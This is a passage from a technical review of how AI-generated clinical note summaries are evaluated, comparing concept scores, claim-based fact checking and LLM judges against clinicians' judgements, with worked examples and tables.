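fact recall = (1/|S|) × Σ [C ⊨ s], summed over the sentences s in S.

*FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) used these formulas to test how well a list of extracted facts represents the note it came from, but they also work for a summary. Liu and colleagues changed the recall formula by splitting the note into claims instead of sentences. This is more lenient because a summary that covers only part of a sentence gets credit for the claims it includes, while the original formula counts a sentence only if the summary covers all of it.

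Both papers adapted the formulas from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DocLens*, which compares a generated text with a clinician's reference. If y is the reference, y′ the generated text, and L(y) and L(y′) their claims,

claim recall = (1/|L(y)|) × Σ [y′ ⊨ l], summed over the claims l in L(y)

claim precision = (1/|L(y′)|) × Σ [y ⊨ l], summed over the claims l in L(y′).

Xie and colleagues use claim precision to measure conciseness, since a true statement that the clinician left out lowers it. To check statements against the input, they have the system cite input lines after each one. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited lines fully support, so a true statement with the wrong citation lowers it. Citation precision is the share of citations that the statements need.

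As with concept scores, low precision against a reference doesn't necessarily mean that a model hallucinated. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) had nine language models answer questions about hospital patients. The models' fact precision against reference answers ranged from 0.17 to 0.63. But when the researchers checked a sample of the answers against the records, 99.2% of the facts were faithful.

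The example note splits into 11 claims: the patient is 72, she is a woman, she has a hip fracture, she has no chest pain, no shortness of breath and no fever overnight, she takes warfarin 2 mg daily, her INR is 2.6, her pain is controlled, she takes Tylenol for it, and her Foley is out. The table shows the results of the source-based formulas, assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

| Summary | Claims | Supported | Fact precision | Recall of the note's 11 claims | Recall of its 6 sentences |
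|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, literal reading | 4 | 2 | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| A, inference allowed | 4 | 4 | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| B (five wrong statements) | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 27% | 0% |
| C (verbatim copy) | 11 | 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D (accurate, abbreviations spelled out) | 5 | 5 | 100% | 45% | 33% |

Summary B, which had perfect concept scores, now has the lowest precision because the note supports only its claims about the fracture, the INR and the Tylenol. Spelling out "SOB" does not lower Summary D's score.

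The verbatim copy still scores 100%, as would any extract from the note. C's claim precision would fall to 5/11, or 45%, with D as the reference. In practice, even a copy might score slightly below 100% against its source. GPT-4o's lists of facts had a fact precision of 97% to 98.5% against their source notes, although experts who reviewed 20 of the lists judged every fact correct. The missing 2 or 3 points probably come mostly from errors by the judge, so a difference of that size between two summarisers may not reflect a real difference in accuracy.

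Fact recall against the source is hard to use on long records. If a stay produced 41 notes with 50 distinct facts each, a faultless 30-claim summary would have a recall of about 1.5%.

### How models split clinical notes

Munnangi and colleagues had four language models, now old, list the facts in 2,168 notes from three hospital systems, then compared the lists. GPT-4o judged the lists' precision and recall.

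| Model | Facts per sentence, nursing notes | Facts per sentence, discharge summaries | Fact precision, nursing notes | Fact recall, nursing notes | Facts that experts judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.37 | 1.30 | 97.5 | 88.9 | 100% |
| o1-mini | 2.42 | 1.55 | 96.6 | 88.5 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.05 | 0.98 | 93.2 | 77.3 | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.58 | 0.60 | 84.1 | 56.6 | 45% |

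On discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as Llama 3. A model that produces fewer facts than there are sentences has usually skipped some sentences, and Llama 3 produced facts for only about a fifth of the sentences in progress notes and discharge summaries. Experts judged only one list of facts in 20 to be complete. Some long notes yielded more than 200 facts, and their lists were still incomplete.

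Any claim the splitter misses goes unchecked. If it skips the sentence with the warfarin dose, the overdose in Summary B cannot affect the summary's score.

The size of the claims also changes the score. Summary B's precision is 37.5% with the eight claims above. If the program checks whole sentences, only one of the four, "Tylenol for pain", passes, and the score is 25%. If it splits the warfarin claim into the drug, the dose and the frequency, five of ten claims pass and the score is 50%. Scores from two studies are comparable only if the same model split the texts with the same instructions.

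Some splits are wrong. In one hospital course that Chung and colleagues processed, a sentence listed several tests and then several conditions the tests had ruled out. The splitter produced the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) classified the faults that arise when answers to patients' questions are split into claims. One answer said that a doctor might suggest a specialist if certain tests were rare. The splitter dropped the "if" and produced "The tests are rare." A similar fault in splitting a clinical summary could turn "hold warfarin if INR exceeds 4" into "hold warfarin", and a judge would then reject a correct instruction. Other faulty claims referred to something without naming it or repeated an earlier claim, which counts the same fact twice.

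Huang and colleagues hand-labelled the claims that three methods extracted from three answers. FActScore, a popular method developed on biographies, produced 75 claims, of which only 14 were valid. Their own prompt, which included medical examples, produced 39, of which 28 were valid. VeriScore produced 10, of which 9 were valid, but it found no claims at all in 15% of a larger set of answers. Three answers are a small sample, though the differences are large. The researchers checked claims against medical literature, which tests factuality, not faithfulness.

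Checking whole sentences avoids these faults, but a sentence that is half right gets a single label. Chung and colleagues also found that 19.8% of the sentences in hospital courses written by doctors made no checkable statement, often because they were fragments, compared with 0.4% of atomic claims.

### Literal support or clinical inference

Summary A's precision depends on whether the judge may infer that the patient is anticoagulated and in the therapeutic range. Researchers disagree about whether to allow such inferences.

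*Beyond Literal Summarization* argues for accepting inference in clinical notes. The assessment section of a SOAP note records conclusions that clinicians often don't say aloud. In the paper's sample consultation, a man describes burning stomach pain after meals and six months of daily ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers. The doctor orders a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that also causes them, but never names a diagnosis. A note limited to what was said would omit the suspected ulcer and wouldn't be very useful.

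Removing the claims that the strict judge flags might also make the plan less safe. The patient is allergic to penicillin, and standard treatment for the bacterium includes a penicillin-family drug, so the generated plan specifies a regimen without penicillin. The strict judge flagged this precaution as a hallucination. Training a system on such verdicts would teach it to leave out warnings.

The paper sorts claims into direct statements, paraphrases (including brand and generic drug names), inferences, speculation and contradictions, and counts only the last two as hallucinations. Its lenient judge can use evidence from any section of the note and looks up terms in medical vocabularies, but it must still reject any drug, dose or test with no equivalent in the conversation. The average hallucination rate it measured was close to the human annotators' rate, while the strict judge's was more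 than three times as high.

That gap makes rejecting inference look worse than it is, because some of the strict judge's mistakes were about vocabulary, such as rejecting "emesis" for vomiting or lisinopril for Zestril, its brand name. A strict judge with a good medical dictionary could accept both and still reject an unstated diagnosis.

Piya and Beheshti (2026) take the opposite position in *AgenticSum*. They count inferred diagnoses, treatments and patient attributes as hallucinations unless the record explicitly supports them, because a fluent but unsupported statement can mislead whoever makes the next decision. A reader can't tell from the note whether a doctor or a program made the diagnosis. VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, so once the note is in the record, an ulcer that no doctor diagnosed could count as support for the same claim in the next summary. VeriFact's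 developers warn that errors can persist in old notes after clinicians have corrected them.

Plausible inferences can be wrong. Septic shock is a common reason for intubation, but it was not the reason in the VeriFact example. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 summaries with imperfect faithfulness scores and found several that described symptoms as improving or resolved without enough evidence.

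The sample note in *Beyond Literal Summarization* has similar problems. It gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history, although he says only that he smoked for about fifteen years. Pack-years are packs per day multiplied by years, so the note assumes a pack a day. The note also gives his age as 54, which nobody mentions in the conversation, and says he quit ten years ago. Under the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2021 guideline, a 54-year-old who quit ten years ago qualifies for lung cancer screening if he has at least 20 pack-years. If this patient smoked a pack and a half a day, the invented figure would wrongly exclude him.

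The lenient judge's verdicts are also questionable. It accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the conversation contains no vital signs. It also accepted a plan to consider a specialist referral, which the doctor never mentioned, on the ground that guidelines recommend it. Like the return precautions that GPT-4 added in the study by Williams and colleagues, the referral plan could mislead the next doctor.

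The summary's level of certainty also matters. The paper's example of an acceptable inference is "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease), but the sample note states "Peptic ulcer disease" without qualification, before the test results are back. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a study of how overconfident diagnoses in notes affect other language models, uses a checker that would treat these as different claims. The checker marks a claim as contradicted if the claim states as fact something the reference only raises as a possibility, and as "not addressed" if the claim is plausible but the reference doesn't mention it.

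The two inferences in Summary A are easy to defend because they follow from a number in the note and a standard range, but an ulcer diagnosis depends on test results the doctor has not yet seen. A checker could label each claim as stated, inferred or unsupported, and report precision with and without the inferred claims. Summary A would then have two stated claims, two inferred and none unsupported. A clinician could confirm the inferences before signing the note.

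### Results from recent systems

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on hospital courses for 100 patients from MIMIC-III. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, and majority vote or discussion settled disagreements. On machine-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the final labels for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims. Clinicians agreed with one another for 84.7% and 88.5%, respectively. The researchers conclude that VeriFact may outperform the average clinician at this task.

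This comparison favours VeriFact, because a consensus has less random error than one person's labels. If clinicians made unrelated mistakes and chose between only two labels, 88.5% agreement between them would mean each matched the truth about 94% of the time, above VeriFact's 88.8%. For sentences, the same calculation gives 92% for clinicians, about level with VeriFact.

Most claims in these summaries were correct, so a program that accepted every claim would agree with the clinicians most of the time. Clinicians disagreed most about the doubtful claims. Agreement was only 34% on atomic claims that at least one of them had marked "Not Supported".

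Liu and colleagues applied claim checking to their collection of 4.6 million rewritten MIMIC notes. Gemini 2.5 split a sample of the notes into more than 10,000 facts and judged each one. The table shows results for notes of over 2,000 words, which the models rewrote either whole or in chunks of about 150 words.

| Model and method | Fact precision | Fact recall | Facts per rewritten note |
|---|---|---|---|
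| Llama 3.1 8B, whole note | 0.904 | 0.309 | 101 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, in chunks | 0.868 | 0.794 | 297 |
| Mistral 7B, whole note | 0.959 | 0.719 | 186 |
| Mistral 7B, in chunks | 0.938 | 0.779 | 251 |

Rewriting in chunks recovered most of the facts that Llama had dropped and lowered precision by less than four points. But precision is a proportion, and the chunked notes contain many more facts. The averages imply roughly 10 unsupported facts in a note that Llama rewrote whole and 39 in one it rewrote in chunks. The researchers think that a model with only part of a note fills the gaps with plausible material. Misreading clinical context was the most common error, and some models mistook blood pressure values for breathing rates. No clinician checked Gemini's verdicts, and the researchers call this part of the study exploratory.

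*CARE* works with sentences. It flags hallucinations, as described earlier, and also omissions. A judge scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to have missed it, and the program flags the sentence if both scores reach their thresholds. To choose these, the program goes through 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, from permissive to strict. For each pair, it tests whether the share of a summary's omissions that go unflagged could exceed 15% on average. It stops at the first pair for which it can't rule this out with 95% confidence, then uses whichever earlier pair flags the fewest sentences. The calibration needs at least 19 documents, because the smallest possible p-value with n documents is 0.85ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 19.

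The importance and coverage thresholds have to be calibrated together. When the researchers calibrated importance alone and then added an untested threshold for coverage, the share of unflagged omissions rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the dataset. Calibrating both together kept it between 2% and 10%, but the method flagged a lot of text for the reader to review, 29% of source sentences for visit notes and 62% for hospital courses.

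The researchers also checked the omission flags against two clinicians' labels. On hospital courses, about 10% of the omissions each clinician identified went unflagged. On visit notes, the figure was 7% for one clinician but 21% for the other, which is above the 15% target. The guarantee applies only to what the labeller considers important.

Three clinicians then did 75 reviews, about half of them with the flags. The share of omissions highlighted by either the clinician or *CARE* rose from 50% without the flags to 79% with them, and review time did not change. Much of that gain comes from counting omissions that only *CARE* highlighted. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50% to 60%, which could be chance (p = 0.08), and they edited hallucinated sentences about as often without a flag as with one.

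Other judges score a whole summary without listing its claims. Ahmad and colleagues, who work for the company behind a cancer care app, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to summarise patients' symptoms and measurements for clinicians, and a Mistral model to rate 103 of the summaries. Mean faithfulness was 0.944 out of 1. A separate factual score averaged 0.992, so it was of little use for telling summaries apart.

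The low scores also needed interpretation. Some summaries lost marks for completeness because the prompt required the patient's name in every sentence and they didn't include it each time. In another case, the judge flagged a summary for dating an assessment 21 November because the date in the data was 21 November 2025, which is the same day. Longer summaries got higher completeness scores (correlations of 0.39 to 0.44) but not higher faithfulness scores. In the study by BN and colleagues, listing and comparing the facts also agreed better with human error counts than a one-step judgement did.

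Xie and colleagues compared claim recall with MEDCON recall on two sections of visit notes. Claim recall, with GPT-4 as the judge, correlated at 0.75 and 0.82 with medical experts' completeness scores, compared with 0.14 and 0.13 for MEDCON. The test exaggerates the gap because it used only pairs of notes that the two metrics ranked in opposite orders. The experts also received the list of reference claims and estimated how many each note covered, which is what claim recall measures.

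### Missing evidence, judge errors and cost

A judge can only use the evidence that the search returns. VeriFact's agreement with clinicians rose as the number of retrieved facts increased from 5 to 50, the most its hardware allowed, and had not levelled off. If the search misses the evidence for 3% of true claims, a faultless 30-claim summary has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. The search may also miss the note that corrects an old one, as with the short passages that Adams and colleagues selected. VeriFact includes dates with the retrieved facts, but changing their order and date format made little difference, and the researchers suspect that the judge made little use of timing information.

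Evidence can be missing from the record too. Doctors writing hospital courses for the VeriFact dataset knew things from the bedside and from other wards that the available notes didn't contain. Even with the two negative labels merged, VeriFact's labels matched clinicians' labels on only 79% of the claims the doctors wrote. A doctor's edits may therefore lower a summary's score, because the additions have no source in the notes.

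The judge also makes mistakes. In the study by Munnangi and colleagues, clinicians labelled 1,036 pairs of texts that GPT-4o had judged. The clinicians rejected 14% of the pairs that GPT-4o had accepted, and GPT-4o missed 4% of the pairs that the clinicians accepted. Agreement among the clinicians was moderate to good (a kappa of 0.67). Newer judges may do better, but an error rate this large would make it impossible to measure hallucination rates of 1% or 2%, such as the one Asgari and colleagues reported. Weak judges often accept claims that the evidence doesn't support. In an example from Xie and colleagues, an open model accepted "no tenderness" as evidence that the abdomen had no masses.

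Strong language models also disagree with each other as judges. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians and language models scored the same answers to clinical cases with the same rubric. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 matched them 28% to 30% of the time. These were reasoning tasks, and judges may do better on summaries. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion.

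A judge may also prefer text from its own model. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models and medical specialists chose between the same anonymous answers to clinical questions. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, and its rankings had a correlation of −0.20 with the specialists'. The correlation was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8.

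Several of the systems in this section are exposed to this problem. In the VeriFact study, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them. In DocLens, GPT-4 judged notes that GPT-4 had written. In *CARE*, GPT-5 supplied the calibration labels and GPT-5-mini the scores. In a simulation where GPT-5 made the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini, the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27% on one dataset, although the target was 15%. Using a judge from a different developer reduces the risk, and calibrating on clinicians' labels removes the risk that the labeling model shares the scoring model's mistakes.

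Automated claim checking costs much less than clinician review, but it isn't free. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the VeriFact labels, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. At that rate, one clinician would need over an hour to check a 30-claim summary. Munnangi and colleagues' judge assessed an average of 114 pairs for each list of facts. *CARE* estimates a cost of $0.87 per document for its longest records, mostly for rating the importance of source sentences. At that price, checking 1,000 discharge summaries a week would cost about $45,000 a year.

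The judge also needs the patient's record, which a hospital may be unable to send to an outside company. Liu and colleagues used Gemini through a cloud service that meets US health privacy rules. VeriFact ran on a single machine with four graphics processors, so the notes never had to leave it. Smaller local models need less computing power, but in the *CARE* study a model with 4 billion parameters met the safety target on visit notes and hospital courses only by flagging every sentence.

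## Testing the metrics against clinicians and reporting them

Concept scores, learned scorers and claim checkers all substitute for a clinician who checks the summary against the record. Before relying on one, a hospital should compare the metric's results with clinicians' judgments, on its own notes and for the decision it has to make. A metric that reliably picks the better of two summarisers may be useless for choosing which individual summaries a doctor should reread.

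### Collecting the clinicians' judgements

The sample should be a random draw from the notes the hospital wants to score, with a summary from each system it is comparing. Choosing notes by their scores distorts the result. In *CTest-Metric*, experts reviewed the 175 CT reports on which eight metrics disagreed most. This distinguishes between the metrics efficiently, but the resulting correlations come from unusual reports.

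Clinicians then mark every error and record its type and severity. The study by Moramarco and colleagues is a good example to follow. Each of their five general practitioners listened to a recording of the consultation, took notes, and then corrected five versions of the written note. Summarisation models wrote four of the versions and the consulting doctor wrote one. The versions were shuffled, and the practitioners were not told that one was human-written. They pasted each incorrect statement and omission into a form and ticked a box if it was critical. Each practitioner spent about 30 hours on the 57 consultations (285 notes).

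User complaints can help in choosing which errors to put on the form. In *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025), Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues turned feedback from over 21,000 consultations into a checklist that an LLM can apply. According to Gupta and colleagues, filtering reduced the 97 candidate questions to 20 and removed common complaints, such as text in the wrong section of the note.

Clinicians can rate a note overall more quickly than they can mark its errors, but overall ratings are much less informative. Gupta and colleagues compared clinicians' ratings of 1,446 notes from a commercial product with the error rates that LLM judges found. The correlation was only −0.15, and notes with the top rating omitted about 21% of the facts from the consultation.

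The number of errors also depends on what annotators count. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2023) compares "Back pain stopped 8 days ago" with the correct "Low back pain started 8 years ago". An annotator finds one error when counting facts but three when highlighting wrong phrases. Annotators also need the source. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, the transcript supported 92% of the content that seemed extra when compared with the reference notes.

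At least two clinicians should mark some of the same summaries, because clinicians who agree about whole notes can still disagree about individual sentences. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, a second clinician relabelled ten of the notes. The two clinicians agreed every time on whether a note contained a hallucination, but their kappa for which sentences were hallucinated was only 0.41. A metric can therefore pass with one clinician and fail with another, as the omission thresholds in *CARE* did.

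Clinicians also miss errors on a single reading. Three clinicians first marked 44 of 1,878 sentences as hallucinated. After a reviewer rechecked every disagreement between their labels and an LLM judge's, the count was 102. The reviewer could see the judge's verdicts, which may have inflated the second count, but some of a metric's apparent false alarms are probably errors that the clinicians missed.

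Disagreement limits how well any metric can do. If the reliability of one clinician's counts is r (0 is none, 1 is perfect) and clinicians' mistakes are unrelated, even a flawless metric would correlate with those counts at only about √r. Averaging k clinicians raises the reliability to

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The practitioners in Moramarco and colleagues' study had an agreement of 0.374 on omissions, which limits a metric's expected correlation to about 0.61 with one practitioner and 0.87 with the average of all five. A study with one reader can't estimate this limit. For example, Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, had a single clinical expert check summaries that they had also scored with word-overlap metrics and SummaC.

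### Correlating each score with each type of error

A metric that correlates with omissions may fail to detect false statements, so each type of error needs its own correlation. Moramarco and colleagues tested 18 metrics this way. The table shows Spearman correlations with the clinicians' error counts, arranged so that a higher value means better agreement. Each metric is averaged over three references: the consulting doctor's note, the practitioners' own notes and their corrected versions of the draft.

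| Measure | Incorrect statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences in the note | 0.520 | 0.183 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.607 | 0.306 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.374 | 0.660 |
| BERTScore | 0.530 | 0.645 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.566 | 0.531 |
| F1 for SNOMED CT concepts | 0.447 | 0.449 |

ROUGE-L compares texts by the longest sequence of words they share in order. Its precision agreed best with the counts of incorrect statements, and its recall was among the best for omissions. Longer notes contained more mistakes, and the number of sentences agreed with the counts of incorrect statements better than the concept score did.

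Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one text into another. It was the best or nearly the best metric for predicting how long clinicians took to correct a note, perhaps because it also measures editing work. But changing "2 mg" to "20 mg" adds only one character, so the overdose in Summary B would barely change the Levenshtein distance.

The design may make all the metrics look better than they are. The consulting doctor's note was one of the five notes tested and also one of the references. If the researchers kept the comparisons of that note with itself, a fifth of the notes matched a reference perfectly, and those notes also had the fewest errors.

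### Comparing systems and comparing summaries

A summary-level correlation uses the score and error count of each summary. A system-level correlation first averages both over each system's summaries, then correlates the averages. The two can differ greatly, as these invented results for three systems show. Each cell gives the number of errors, then the metric's score.

| System | Note 1 (short) | Note 2 | Note 3 (long) | Average |
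|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 errors, 0.80 | 1 error, 0.85 | 2 errors, 0.90 | 1 error, 0.85 |
| Y | 1 error, 0.70 | 2 errors, 0.75 | 3 errors, 0.80 | 2 errors, 0.75 |
| Z | 2 errors, 0.60 | 3 errors, 0.65 | 4 errors, 0.70 | 3 errors, 0.65 |

The system-level correlation between errors and scores is −1 because the system with fewer errors always has the higher average score. Over all nine summaries the correlation is −0.32. Within any one system it is +1, so the summary with the most errors has the best score. In this example, long notes give a system more chances to make mistakes and also raise the score. The metric would help a hospital choose system X, but a hospital that already used X and reread its lowest-scoring summaries would be rereading the ones with the fewest errors.

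System-level correlations also depend on very few data points. A metric that scored at random would rank three systems correctly one time in six.

### How much a small sample settles

The usual 95% interval for a correlation r from n summaries comes from converting r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), calculating z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting the two ends back. For an observed correlation of 0.5, the results are:

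| Summaries | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 40 | 0.22 to 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

Forty summaries are too few to distinguish a metric with a correlation of 0.5 from one with 0.3 or 0.6. The formula for the confidence interval also assumes that the summaries are independent. If several systems summarised the same note, the interval should come from resampling whole notes, as Fox and colleagues did with whole consultations.

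Small samples are even weaker evidence about rare errors. If clinicians read 20 summaries and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 summaries with no serious error.

### Seven datasets and 21 metrics

Ben Abacha and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, using seven datasets. For three of them, annotators with medical training listed and compared the facts in 400 short sections of visit notes, 182 radiology summaries and 54 full notes. For the other four, annotators highlighted wrong or missing phrases in over 9,200 sections of in-house notes. The researchers tried more than 50 metrics and variants and kept 21, partly because of their results on some of the same data, so the published correlations are probably a little too high.

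FactCC and QUALS did poorly in the first tests and were not among the final 21 metrics. The researchers attribute the poor results to the difference between general and clinical text.

The table shows the metrics' average correlations with the annotators' results. A good metric has a strong positive correlation with factual recall, which is measured here against the reference note, and a strong negative correlation with the two error rates.

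| Metric | Factual recall | Omission rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIST (UMLS embeddings) | 0.55 | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.64 | −0.46 | −0.20 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 0.04 | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.66 | −0.47 | −0.19 |
| BARTScore | 0.19 | −0.29 | −0.37 |
| MedBARTScore | 0.17 | −0.28 | −0.38 |

MIST, one of the researchers' own metrics, matches concepts by embeddings that a model learned from UMLS. For the summary's concepts S and the reference's concepts R, the paper gives

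MIST = (1/|R|) × Σ max cos(c, r), summed over the concepts c in S,

where the maximum is over the concepts r in R. If the code follows this formula, an invented concept raises the score whenever it resembles anything in the reference. A summary that matched all five reference concepts would score 1.00, and adding four invented concepts with a similarity of 0.3 each would raise it to 1.24. That would help explain why MIST follows recall and is blind to hallucinations.

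MedBARTScore, the best metric for hallucinations, is BARTScore with double weight on medical words, which improved the correlation by only 0.01. Its correlation of −0.38 with hallucination rates accounts for about 14% of their variation. The annotators' agreement with each other (a correlation of 0.67) implies a limit of about 0.82 on the size of any metric's correlation, so their disagreement explains only part of the gap between MedBARTScore and a perfect correlation.

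The averages hide large differences between datasets. ROUGE-1 precision correlated at −0.73 with hallucinations in the 54 full notes but at −0.16 in the 400 short sections. The researchers warn that the in-house reference notes began as machine-written drafts, which makes shared wording more likely and favours word-overlap scores. ClinicalBLEURT, which they trained on graded sections of in-house notes, was the best metric for hallucinations in three of the four section types. On full notes from the same collection, its correlation was in the wrong direction, at 0.09.

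The researchers also ranked metrics by an aggregate score that combines factual F1, hallucinations and omissions, with F1 weighted double. BERTScore recall tied for first at 0.49, and ROUGE-1 recall scored 0.48, although both are weak on hallucinations. The ranking therefore mostly favors metrics that measure recall.

### Generated diagnoses

In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (2024), Croxford, Gao and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 for likely diagnoses based on 186 hospital progress notes. Physicians and other medical professionals then scored the resulting 768 diagnoses for plausibility, specificity and omissions. The researchers correlated the combined score with ten metrics of four kinds: word overlap, UMLS-based scores, embeddings from medical language models, and models trained to predict human ratings.

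SapBERT Score, which compares words using a model trained on UMLS names, performed best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.185, compared with 0.113 for ROUGE-L and 0.060 for an F1 over CUIs. No metric was significantly better than ROUGE-L. Three of the ten metrics had Pearson correlations whose intervals excluded zero, but the correlations for two of them, clinicalBLEURT and clinicalBART Score, were negative, so they tended to give better scores to worse answers.

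The paper's confidence interval for SapBERT's Spearman correlation is 0.180 to 0.189, which is far too narrow for 186 notes. The usual formula gives about 0.04 to 0.32, close to the paper's interval for the Pearson correlation (0.026 to 0.306). The researchers also cite as evidence for SapBERT that its typical score did not differ significantly from the human one, but two sets of scores can have the same median and still rank the answers in unrelated orders.

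Diagnosis is a harder test than summarisation because a sound diagnosis may be missing from the reference list. The low correlations do not directly apply to UMLS-Recall on a nursing note, but they give no reason to trust CUI overlap as a measure of accuracy.

### Validations on newer models

All of these studies scored text from models that are now old. Since then, researchers have begun to validate LLM judges, with much better results. In 2025, Croxford and colleagues had GPT-o3-mini and seven physicians rate summaries by GPT-4o and two open models on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. The judge's agreement with the physicians was 0.818 on 40 test summaries and 0.710 on diagnosis summaries from the same source as the 2024 study.

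The published interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is about as wide as you would expect from 250 independent ratings. Counting only the 40 summaries as independent would give roughly 0.68 to 0.90, so the researchers probably treated ratings of the same summary as independent. The overall figure also combines accuracy with qualities such as organisation, so it does not show how well the judge detected hallucinations. Some of the researchers work for Epic, which sells a chart summariser.

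Fox and colleagues show that agreement on ratings does not mean a judge can catch errors. Of their conventional judges that returned a score, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with a planted omission and 6.5% of notes without one. Two methods that first list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note did better. The first flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of notes without one, and the second flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Even the second method missed more than 60% of the omissions, and thresholds that worked on the test notes did not work on notes from commercial products.

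Learned scorers have become better at detecting some errors. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tests a new scorer, Jev, on radiology sentences with planted errors. When the error was a false negation, Jev scored the wrong sentence below a correct one 97.7% of the time. Results were similar when the error changed the location or severity. Single sentences from a standardised kind of report are a much easier test than a hospital course.

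*Measuring the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, a review of 37 studies, found that word-overlap scores dominate published evaluations. They can still be informative. For reports on dental and facial scans, *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) found absolute correlations of 0.43 to 0.56 between BLEU or ROUGE-L and clinicians' judgements, including 0.45 to 0.48 for medical safety. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) averages seven scores into one to reduce the influence of any single metric. But all seven measure resemblance to a reference note, so averaging can't remove a weakness they share, such as changing little when a negation is reversed.

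None of these newer studies validates a UMLS score against clinicians. The older conclusion is therefore unchanged, and concept counting has some value for measuring recall but very little for detecting hallucinations.

### An error-injection test

To test whether a metric misses dangerous errors, a user can take summaries that a clinician has confirmed as correct, put one error in a copy of each, and score both versions against the same note. The table shows the scores for Summary D of the example note with and without "Foley removed" added. The scores assume a perfect extractor and, for fact precision, a perfect judge.

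| Change to the summary | New text | UMLS-Recall | UMLS-FDR | Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Reverse a negation | Chest pain, no shortness of breath | 67% | 0% | 83% |
| Multiply a dose by ten | Warfarin 20 mg daily | 67% | 0% | 83% |
| Swap in another patient's drug | Metoprolol 50 mg daily | 56% | 17% | 83% |
| Make an old finding current | Foley in place | 67% | 0% | 83% |
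| Omit a drug | INR 2.6 (warfarin deleted) | 56% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless rewording | Anticoagulated with warfarin 2 mg daily | 67% | 14% | 100% |

The concept scores respond to the wrong drug and the missing drug but not to the other errors. UMLS-FDR also rises almost as much for the harmless rewording as for the wrong drug. The test therefore needs harmless edits as well as errors, and a metric passes only if it responds more strongly to the errors.

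The result for each type of error should be the share of pairs in which the flawed version scores worse than the correct one, counting ties as half. A metric that always gives both versions the same score gets 50%. With 40 pairs and no ties, a metric has to order at least 27 correctly to beat chance at the 5% level. Results for different types should stay separate. In the Jev study, an NLI model did slightly better than Jev across all the planted errors, but only because they included typos and repetition. Jev did better on factual errors alone.

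An LLM can plant the errors, but someone has to check them. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), clinicians found one "flawed" radiology report that was identical to the original and a supposed negation error that only changed "In comparison with" to "Compared with". *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) accepts an edit only if it contains exactly one error, of the intended type, that could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

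When planting a dose error in a summary that mentions the dose twice, change both mentions, or the text will contradict itself. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) follows this rule when it plants errors in the action logs of clinical AI agents. One of its control edits, meant to be harmless, adds a trailing zero to a number. That is a poor control for doses, because a hurried reader can mistake 2.0 mg for 20 mg.

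Omissions are the hardest errors to introduce deliberately, because notes often state the same fact more than once. Fox and colleagues tried to remove 126 facts completely, but only 71 attempts passed their checks. The others failed mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the edited note read unnaturally.

Failing this test is a good reason to reject a metric for that type of error, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor. Gupta and colleagues' judges found 109 of 126 sentences that the researchers had moved to the wrong section of a note, but only 13% of the misplaced content that clinicians had complained about in real notes.

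### A report for one system

The following table reports on an invented summariser for nursing notes. All the figures are illustrative.

| Item | Result | What it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1,000, drawn at random from four wards; one summary each; model and prompt version on file | Which notes do the results describe? | Other wards and other kinds of note |
| Length and copying | 46% of the note's words; coverage 0.61; density 2.4 | How much shorter is the summary, and how much is copied? | All errors of content |
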